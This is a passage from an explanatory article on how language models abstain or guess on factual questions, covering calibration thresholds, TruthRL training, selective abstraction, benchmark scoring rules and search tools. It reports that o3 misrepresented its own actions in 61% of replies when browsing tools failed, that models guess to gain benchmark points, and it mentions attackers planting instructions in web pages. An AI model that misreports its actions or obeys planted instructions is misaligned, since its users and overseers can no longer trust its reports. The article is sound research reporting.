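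With the 1,000 answers above, the developer can release the two more confident groups, which contain 95 errors. Counting the new question as one more error gives 96 out of 1,001, or 9.6%. Under the theorem, a new question then has at most a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer. Adding the last group would bring the errors to 245, well over the 10% limit.

Terven and colleagues point out that this probability covers all questions, including those the model declines. In the example, the method's guarantee holds, but 13.6% of the answers users receive are wrong, and a user who receives an answer probably cares more about that rate.

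The guarantee also assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. This assumption fails if users start asking about other subjects. Even when it holds, the limit applies only to the average error rate, so a model could make errors on 2% of questions about capitals and 40% of questions about birthdays. The guarantee also sets no minimum on the share of questions the model answers, so with a useless confidence score, the method would meet the limit by declining nearly everything.

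### Training a model to abstain

A threshold filters a model's answers without changing the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model by scoring its replies to many questions and making the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This is the rule with L = 1, so the ideal model would answer whenever it had more than a 50% chance of being right.

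For each question, the model generates a group of replies, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the group contains only errors and abstentions, the abstentions score above average, so the model learns to abstain more. If the group also contains correct answers, the model tends to abstain less. An ordinary reward gives −1 to anything except a correct answer, so an abstention scores no better than an error. Under that reward, the models almost entirely stopped abstaining.

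Wei and colleagues trained two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages without access to any documents:

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Ordinary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
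| | Ordinary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

TruthRL made 61% fewer errors than the untrained Llama model and gave only 3% fewer correct answers. This comparison understates the loss, because the same model can learn to answer 36.7% of questions correctly when trained with the ordinary reward. Compared with training on the ordinary reward, TruthRL reduced correct answers by 16% for Llama and 35% for Qwen, while reducing errors by 68% and 82%. The losses are real, but smaller than one might fear given how far errors fell.

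When the TruthRL models answered, they were still wrong about 40% of the time. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, both models gave more wrong answers than right ones (16.0% wrong and 8.2% right for Llama), so they would have scored higher by never answering. They had learned something general about when to abstain, but not enough to apply the 50% threshold to unfamiliar questions.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% lowered the share of wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and the share of right answers by 1.1. Raising it to 75% lowered them by another 3.6 and 6.1 points respectively, so the model lost more right answers for each wrong answer it avoided.

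They conclude that 0 is the best reward for an abstention, but their main score also gives abstentions 0. If that score gave abstentions 0.5, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would have scored higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on what users want.

Terven and colleagues had less success with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B in four ways, three times each, but the results varied so much between runs that they could not establish that any of their changes helped. The best of the four answered 27.6% of the trivia questions, and 22.1% of those answers were wrong. The trained judge did better, with 30.9% of the questions answered and 14.5% of those answers wrong. Its three training runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

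If every reply in a group is an attempt to answer, a harsher penalty lowers all the scores by the same amount. The ranking within the group doesn't change, so the model learns nothing about the penalty. It has to abstain sometimes before training can teach it when to abstain. But Terven and colleagues used only 504 questions for reinforcement learning and 2,000 for the judge, and they don't claim that the method can't work, which would be hard to argue given the results from TruthRL.

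Training can also make models worse at abstaining. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, includes questions with missing information or false premises. According to Yona and colleagues, it showed that extended reasoning made models less likely to abstain when they should. They suggest this happens because developers reward models for reasoning through to an answer, which leads the models to justify wrong answers. It is unclear whether the newest models still have this problem. Some reasoning models now abstain on a large share of questions about obscure facts, but noticing a false premise is a different skill from noticing that one doesn't know a date.

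### Giving a vaguer answer

A model that is unsure of a detail can often say something less specific that is still true. In February 2023, a demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard included the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the first such pictures came nearly two decades earlier. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) points out that "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been correct and still informative.

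Their method, selective abstraction, applies this to long answers:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into short claims.
2. It states its confidence in each claim.
3. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in each version.
4. It keeps the most specific version above the threshold and rewrites the answer.

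Coverage now has to measure how much information remains, not how many questions the model attempts. Goren and colleagues estimate this from the number of things a claim could describe. Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. On a logarithmic scale of information from 0 to 1, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing the first claim with the second keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting it keeps none.

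The tests covered five models, on biographies and on questions about 38 subjects. Compared with deleting uncertain claims, selective abstraction reduced the area under the error-coverage curve by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on the other questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Selective abstraction also beat asking the model to revise each uncertain claim without writing the series of vaguer versions, but by an average of only 7% on biographies and 8% on the other questions.

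Goren and colleagues also used a method modelled on conformal prediction to choose the confidence threshold. They calibrated it on 30% of the prompts, and the error rates on the rest were close to the target on average, with some variation between runs.

Selective abstraction depends on the model's stated confidence, so it leaves a misconception stated with 98% confidence unchanged. It also helps less with short questions. "Some time in autumn" would be a true answer to a question about Adam Kalai's birthday, but it wouldn't help someone filling in a form. For long answers, human and automated judges generally preferred the vaguer versions, though the strength of that preference varied by model. For many uses, selective abstraction seems better than refusing to answer.

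### How researchers score current models

SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 short questions by Haas and colleagues, is one of the main tests of recall. Results usually include accuracy, attempted accuracy (accuracy on only the questions the model answers) and F1, the harmonic mean of those two. A model that abstains from everything gets no credit under F1, but the penalty for errors is small. An extra answer raises F1 on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so a model with an F1 of 0.6 gains from any guess with a chance above 30%.

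AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, has a stricter score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. An automated system wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and the benchmark's makers filtered them for difficulty and ambiguity. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The model has no search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

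Another model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The results have three main measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. This is the rule with L = 1.
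- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It uses "hallucination" in the broad sense.

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's responses other than correct answers that are wrong answers rather than abstentions, though it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that abstains from every question has a rate of 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results was 1%, for a model with only a billion parameters. A model that small can't store many obscure facts, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question.

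### Where the best models stand

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis updated its AA-Omniscience benchmark to v1.1, removing questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on v1.1, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists the highest net scores on 1 November 2026 as 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

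We can calculate Fable 5.1's error rate and Carbon's accuracy from these figures. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, so if A is its accuracy, it got 0.11 × (1 − A) of the questions wrong. Its net score is A − 0.11 × (1 − A) = 0.54, which gives an accuracy of about 59%.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score wasn't among the top three, so it was at most 46. By the same calculation, its accuracy was at most about 48%.

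| Model (v1.1) | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At most 48% | 2–4% | At least 50% | At least 4% |

("Neither" includes partially correct answers, and rounding makes Carbon's row add up to 101%.)

Carbon's rate of correct answers is nine points lower than Fable 5.1's, but its rate of wrong answers is 17 points lower. Carbon is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

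Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement made about 600 questions public. Developers may have trained on them, but there is little sign that this inflated the scores. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

### Two claims about progress

Yona and colleagues compared the results of many models on SimpleQA Verified and found that most rarely abstained and made many errors. The models that abstained more gave fewer correct answers. No model came close to high accuracy both on all questions and on the questions it attempted, and the researchers conjecture that language models can't currently achieve this.

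Carbon comes closer to that corner than Yona and colleagues' account suggests. When it gives a definite answer, it is right about 93% of the time, and it still answers 59% of a difficult set of questions correctly. No model has reached the corner on AA-Omniscience yet, because none has both Fable 5.1's accuracy and Carbon's error rate. But Carbon's 59% is not very far below Fable 5.1's 68%, and the gap may not last. Carbon appeared after Yona and colleagues published their paper in May 2026, so they may have been right about the models available then.

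The results on the original AA-Omniscience allow a rough test of their other claim, that most progress has come from added knowledge:

| Model (original version) | When tested | Net score | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 5 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 13 | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Spring 2026 | 33 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
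| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

Gemini 3 Pro took the lead from Claude 4.1 Opus by giving many more right answers, though it also gave more wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes the model's score mainly to accuracy. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives its hallucination rate as 88%, which means that it guessed almost every time it didn't know the answer.

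Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is the main counterexample. Artificial Analysis put its accuracy at 55% in March 2026, almost the same as the older model's, but its wrong answers fell from 41% to 22%, which raised the net score by 20 points. In April, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results showed GPT-5.5 slightly ahead on accuracy, at 57%, but 13 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on net score because it made many more errors.

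From Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1, the net score rose by 38 points, of which 31 came from more right answers and 7 from fewer wrong ones. This supports the claim that most of the gains came from added knowledge. However, accuracy also depends on how often a model attempts an answer. Claude 4.1 Opus gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to a third of the questions, and it might have got some of them right by guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a developer can cut errors substantially without waiting for a model with more knowledge.

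### How many correct answers a model withholds

None of these scores shows how many correct answers a model withheld, because that depends on what it would have said to the questions it declined. Carbon's 59% could come from a model that would get 60% right if it had to answer everything, in which case abstaining loses it almost no correct answers. It could also come from a model that would get 90% right and is withholding about a third of its correct answers.

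Comparing Carbon with Fable 5.1 doesn't isolate the effect of caution, because the two models have stored different facts. The nine-point gap between them could come from correct answers that Carbon withheld or from facts it never stored. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got 16% of the original AA-Omniscience questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lowest at the time. Its accuracy was 20 points lower than Claude 4.1 Opus's, but that gap doesn't measure the effect of caution either, because smaller models generally store fewer facts.

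The plot by Yona and colleagues has the same problem. The models that abstain more may have lower accuracy because they withhold correct answers, or because they could answer fewer questions correctly to begin with. The plot is good evidence of which combinations of accuracy and errors existed, but not of how much abstaining lowers accuracy. Measuring that requires comparing a model with itself, as Şenol did by having the same models answer with and without a threshold.

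Carbon's scores do limit the share of correct answers it could have withheld. If it had to answer every question, the 5% it got wrong would presumably stay wrong, so it could get at most 95% right. That means it withheld at most 39% of the answers it would have gotten right. If it would have gotten 68% right, as Fable 5.1 did, it withheld only 14% of them. The simulated model of Yona and colleagues lost 52% of its correct answers to reach the same error rate of 5% of all questions. Carbon can't have lost that large a share, because it would have needed to know the answers to 122% of the questions.

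The simulation is therefore too pessimistic for at least one current model, though this doesn't show that Carbon's loss is small. Artificial Analysis tells every model to answer only if it is confident. Running Carbon again on the same questions, but telling it to answer all of them, would show how many correct answers it withholds.

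## How scoring rewards guessing, and scoring rules that do not

Kalai and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Asked SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with no further instructions, the model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. They then told it that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should guess when unsure. It declined only 1.5% of the questions, and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Without that instruction, then, it had given about 27% fewer correct answers and 73% fewer wrong ones.

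Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, but they raised the model's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, and accuracy is the score most tests report.

### Why a model should always guess

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Someone who picks a random date for each of 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about 3 right and 997 wrong, and will still score higher than someone who leaves all 1,000 blank.

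Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Each question has a finite number of possible responses, and the grader accepts at least one that isn't an abstention. The chances of the grader accepting each non-abstaining response therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one such response has some chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues rightly call the proof trivial in OpenAI's 2025 version of the paper. The proof also applies to a model with a search tool whenever the search finds nothing useful.

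This kind of scoring can also rank models in the wrong order. For example, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini in the ordinary test because it guessed more often. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, 21.8% to 20.2%.

OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The claim is that they encourage guessing indirectly, because developers use test scores to choose between training data, designs and versions of a model. If one version guesses where another abstains, the one that guesses scores higher and the developer keeps it. Training can have the same effect more directly. Chris Hay, an IBM engineer quoted by IBM Think, said on a company podcast that reinforcement learning is like giving the model a cookie for each right answer, so it never learns to say "I don't know". The TruthRL experiments support this, since two small models almost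 entirely stopped abstaining when only correct answers earned a reward. The evidence that public benchmarks have this effect is more circumstantial.

### Ten popular benchmarks

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined how ten influential benchmarks score the answer "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit. The benchmarks came from four leaderboards: Stanford's HELM Capabilities, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

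The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' messages on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions call for a score of 3 or 4 if a reply doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 if it is fair but has flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

The review is small, and some of the nine tests have little to do with factual errors. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary of at least 300 words without commas, and it's hard to see when a model should decline to do that. Some of the many HELM tests outside its main leaderboard also accept abstentions. One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Still, the review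 covered tests that developers cite when they release a model, and a cautious model would lose points on nearly all of them.

People may not use a better test as intended. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, which grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper describes an ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and skips those it isn't confident about. But developers often report only the accuracy.

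This is why Kalai and colleagues doubt that another hallucination test would help much. They contrast hallucination with the habit of starting replies with "Certainly", which one test could fix because dropping the word barely affects a model's scores on other tests. A model that abstains, however, loses points on every test that measures accuracy.

### Answering twice

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way of reducing errors on four models to show how scoring affects what developers adopt. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

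Here are the results before and after adding this check. A correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −1. The percentage of wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
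| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it removed many more wrong answers than right ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed about a seventh of the correct answers and two-thirds of the errors. If a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, the check is worthwhile for every model.

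The check is crude, and Kalai and colleagues chose it for its simplicity. It needs at least two answers to every question, and it can't catch a mistake that the model repeats, such as Gemma's claim that BMW makes the Volvo B58. With the check, 37% of the answers Claude Opus 4.5 gave were still wrong. The experiment also doesn't compare the models fairly, because they ran on default settings at different costs. It is unclear which OpenAI model was tested, because the paper names GPT-5, but the notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2.

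### Telling the model how it will be scored

Researchers have penalised wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues propose also telling the model the penalty, and they call a question that states it an open rubric. India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have likewise deducted marks for wrong answers and said so in their instructions, so candidates could work out when a guess was worth making.

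An open rubric can describe the same incentive as a penalty for errors or as a reward for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 turns these scores into 1, 0 and −3, which penalizes errors instead of rewarding abstentions. In both versions, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 75%.

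The researchers used the reward version because it is easier to understand. They repeated the SimpleQA experiment with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose.

At a threshold of 0, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers changed the check. The model now picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining when they disagreed. These are the scores before and after adding the check, with the rule stated in the question:

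| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check now improved every score, including accuracy, and also helped at penalties of 3 and 9, so a developer would have no reason to reject it. However, the gain in accuracy comes from picking the better of two answers, which is a different technique from abstaining. The result shows that a developer can offer both techniques without losing accuracy, as long as the model can identify which one suits the test.

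Stating the penalty without adding a check also helped. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess, so its usual caution had kept it from giving about a fifth of the correct answers it could give.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models correctly interpreted the higher penalties as a reason to abstain more, but they overestimated how often they were right.

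### Would this change how models treat users?

Real users almost never say how much harm a wrong answer would do them. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests are more realistic in this respect. They suggest that a test could leave the penalty unstated but vary it with the harm an error would do, to measure whether a model can judge the stakes for itself. They admit that assessing harms is difficult. A business that builds a product on a model could also state the penalty in the system message, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. This seems practical for a hospital or a law firm, but less so for a general chatbot, where the harm from an error might vary widely from one user to the next.

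No single penalty suits every use either, which is one of the main reasons to tell the model what the penalty is. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, which answers were best to give depended on the penalty, so developers would argue about which penalty a test should use. A model that knows the penalty can adjust which answers it gives. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that the thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, without making the test unfair.

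A more serious problem is that a model may learn to abstain only when a question mentions the scoring. Kalai and colleagues regard adapting to the instructions as an advantage, since people also guess more in exams than in everyday life. But an open-rubric test doesn't measure how a model behaves when no penalty is stated. A developer could build a model that does well at every stated penalty and guesses the rest of the time. Open rubrics would show whether a model can abstain sensibly, but somebody would still have to test whether it does so for ordinary users.

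Developers also compete on accuracy, and an optional test with penalties won't stop them. Kalai and colleagues propose adding open rubrics to the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench. Accuracy would still be reported as the score with no penalty, so a company could show that its model can abstain and still make its usual comparison. This is sensible, but it depends on the people who run the leaderboards. It also costs more, because each extra threshold requires another run of the test. The SimpleQA experiment, with four thresholds and four models, cost $2,779.

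The three categories of correct, incorrect and abstained are also too few. A reply such as "I would guess 15 June" is neither a confident answer nor an abstention, so if the date is wrong, a grader has to treat it either as an ordinary error or as no answer. Kalai and colleagues say that tests should eventually take such wording into account.

Perfect incentives would change how many answers developers are willing to give up for fewer errors, and would give developers a reason to look for better signals of when a model is wrong, but wouldn't themselves provide those signals. If Yona and colleagues are right that the available signals are weak for obscure facts, a model scored under such incentives would still have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, told IBM's podcast that developers would also need tools to verify what models write.

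### Who penalises wrong answers now

Some leaderboards have started to count errors against a model. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026), one of these tests, AA-Omniscience, makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Both weights stayed the same in version 5.0, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka.

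This can be enough to make guessing a bad strategy on that test. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and leaves 25 blank, so its hallucination rate is 50%. If the index is a plain weighted average, the model earns 5 points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucinations, or 7.5 in total. If it guesses on the blank questions and gets 5 of them right, it earns 5.5 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate rises to 100% and it earns nothing for avoiding hallucinations. Its total falls by two points, which was the gap between the joint leaders of the index and the model in third place in September 2026.

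Oddly, under this measure the model's total would still be 7.5 even if it got all 25 of the blank questions right. It would earn 7.5 for accuracy, but its hallucination rate would again be 100%, because it would have got all the other questions wrong. A net score avoids this problem.

The penalty hasn't stopped models that guess a lot from leading the index. Claude Opus 5 led an earlier version in July 2026 with a score of 61, while its hallucination rate rose to 50%. The Decoder attributed the rise to the model answering more often when unsure. Most of the index measures other things, such as coding and office work, so a model can easily make up for the points it loses to the penalty.

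Artificial Analysis scores its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey more strictly. It says graders check each finished document against the sources and give no credit if they find a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. This encourages a model to leave out details it can't support, though it doesn't reward refusing the task.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has adopted net scores in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Kalai and colleagues cite its card for Claude Opus 4.6 as a recent example. According to hugobowne's guide *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the card for Claude Mythos Preview also treats the net score as the main measure on three tests of recall. On one of them, a set of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard, the model got 60.1% right, was unsure about 12.9%, and got the remaining 27.0% wrong, for a net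 score of about 33.

Reporting a net score doesn't necessarily make the next model more cautious. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The extra answers therefore gained it nothing at a penalty of 1, and would have hurt it at any higher penalty. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about half as many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience as its predecessor. That improvement came a few months after the benchmark appeared, so developers may have been responding to the scores, but the timing alone doesn't show that the benchmark caused it.

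Most of these scoring rules have penalties but no open rubrics. AA-Omniscience comes closest. It tells the model that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better. Public scores don't reveal what a developer rewards during training, where a penalty would affect the model most directly. TruthRL shows that such a penalty can work after pretraining. Changing pretraining is riskier. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM Think that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction at that stage might make a model worse overall, because researchers don't fully understand why ordinary pretraining works so well.

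## How far search and checking tools remove errors

Limits on stored knowledge matter less if a model can look things up. A model with a search tool doesn't need to have stored the year a small museum opened, as long as someone has published it where the model can find it. This is a good objection to much of the pessimism about rare facts, and search removes many errors. But search replaces recalling a fact with several smaller tasks, and a model can fail at any of them.

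### Following one question through a search

One question in *The FACTS Leaderboard* is about the drug with ID DB11978 in the DrugBank database. It asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted the drug orphan designation, a status for treatments of rare diseases. The answer is October.

A model with a search tool has to decide when to use it, and searching can't help with a question that has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future, some have a false premise (how many eggs do tigers lay?), and some leave out necessary information (what is the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state?). The models correctly declined or objected to an average of 53.6% of the unanswerable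 questions without search and 47.7% with it. (Both averages are calculated from the models' individual scores; the paper prints 54.7% for the first.) Most of the drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only 2.5 points on average, so the evidence that search makes models worse at abstaining is weaker than the overall figure suggests.

Next, the model has to write a query. A page about European drug regulation probably won't contain the code DB11978, so pasting in the whole question may find nothing useful. The model needs to look up the drug's name and then search for its designation. *The FACTS Leaderboard* has 932 questions of this type, made by replacing a name with a description, as in "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". On such questions, the Gemini models then available got 30% right without search and 38% with it. Search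 therefore fixed few of the errors, even though the facts came from Wikipedia. The scores don't separate the remaining errors caused by bad queries from those caused by misreading the results.

The model also has to choose sources. The American regulator grants orphan designations too, so a page about the wrong agency could give the wrong month. Xie and colleagues had six models search four collections: current Wikipedia, a copy from 2018, a noisy set of web pages without Wikipedia, and the live web. Accuracy on answerable questions ranged only from 70.1% with the noisy pages to 72.3% with the live web. But the models kept searching when the results were poor. The cost per correct response, which counts the text a model reads and writes plus a charge for each search, was 3.6 times as high with the noisy pages as with current Wikipedia. Attackers can also plant instructions in a web page to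 change the model's behaviour, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training models to ignore these.

A model that finds the right page must still read it correctly. A page about a drug may give separate dates for its application, designation and approval. *The FACTS Leaderboard* tests reading separately by giving a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and telling it to use nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9% and GPT-5 at 69.6%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, although it was much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at questions that require search. The test asks for long replies such as summaries, and finding one date is probably easier. Still, a model given the right document can write something that the document doesn't support. Such errors are also hard to detect automatically, since all the methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu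 tried on them scored close to chance.

If the page conflicts with what the model has stored, the model has to choose between them. Xie and colleagues studied a related problem, using a language model to sort the documents found for unanswerable questions. Some misleadingly supported an answer, while others indicated that there wasn't one. Depending on the model, models correctly abstained 16 to 20% of the time when they found only misleading documents, and 89 to 99% of the time when they found only documents indicating that there was no answer. This suggests that models mostly follow the documents they find. But the researchers didn't control which documents each question turned up, and some questions may be easier to recognise as unanswerable and also have more pages explaining the problem. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13 to 22% of those found, probably because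 people rarely write about what nobody knows.

Finally, the reply has to describe the search accurately. OpenAI tested this by asking questions that required browsing and disabling the browsing tool or making it return errors. It classed replies as deceptive if they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, which 61% of o3's replies did, compared with 11% of GPT-5's. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 9.1%, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so training has made this failure much rarer but hasn't eliminated it.

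### The same models with and without search

OpenAI also measured how much browsing reduces errors in long answers. It gave models the same prompts with browsing on and off, then had o3 list the factual claims in each answer and check them on the web. The prompts asked about broad concepts, about specific objects such as people or places, and for biographies of notable people. Two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give the share of claims that were wrong:

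| Model | Browsing | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Browsing removed about three-quarters of o3's and GPT-5's errors in biographies, which are full of names and dates that a model may not have stored, but only 24% of o3's errors about concepts and 36% of GPT-5's. On all three sets of prompts, replacing o3 with GPT-5, even without browsing, reduced errors more than adding browsing to o3.

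On short questions, search can make up for a lot of missing knowledge. In the test by Xie and colleagues, it raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3 billion parameters, went from 43.3% to 64.2%. None of the nine models scored that high without search, including two with 235 billion parameters. This strongly supports the objection that storage limits matter less once a model can search. But even with search, the small model failed on more than a third of these questions, all of which had known answers.

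The best models do better, even on harder questions. The search test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* excludes any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, so the remaining ones are harder than what people usually look up. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8% right and declined 4.4%, leaving about 12% wrong, with an average of 3.4 searches per question. GPT-5 got 77.7% right and about 13% wrong, while Claude 4.5 Opus got 73.2% right and about 10% wrong. These scores don't show how much search helped, because the leaderboard's test of recall uses different questions.

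In real conversations, however, 4.5% of GPT-5's claims contained an error and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. GPT-5 averaged 7.2 correct claims per response, so it made roughly one faulty claim for every three responses. For o3, 12.7% of claims were wrong and 22.0% of responses had a major error. OpenAI's grader was itself a language model, and people who checked its verdicts agreed with only 75% of them. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader usually found more real errors than the people did.

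In December 2025, OpenAI reported that, with browsing on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong in each of five fields, including law, finance and news. OpenAI cautions that the share of responses containing an error is much higher, because most responses make many claims. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 10% of responses with ten claims will contain an error.

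### What journalists found

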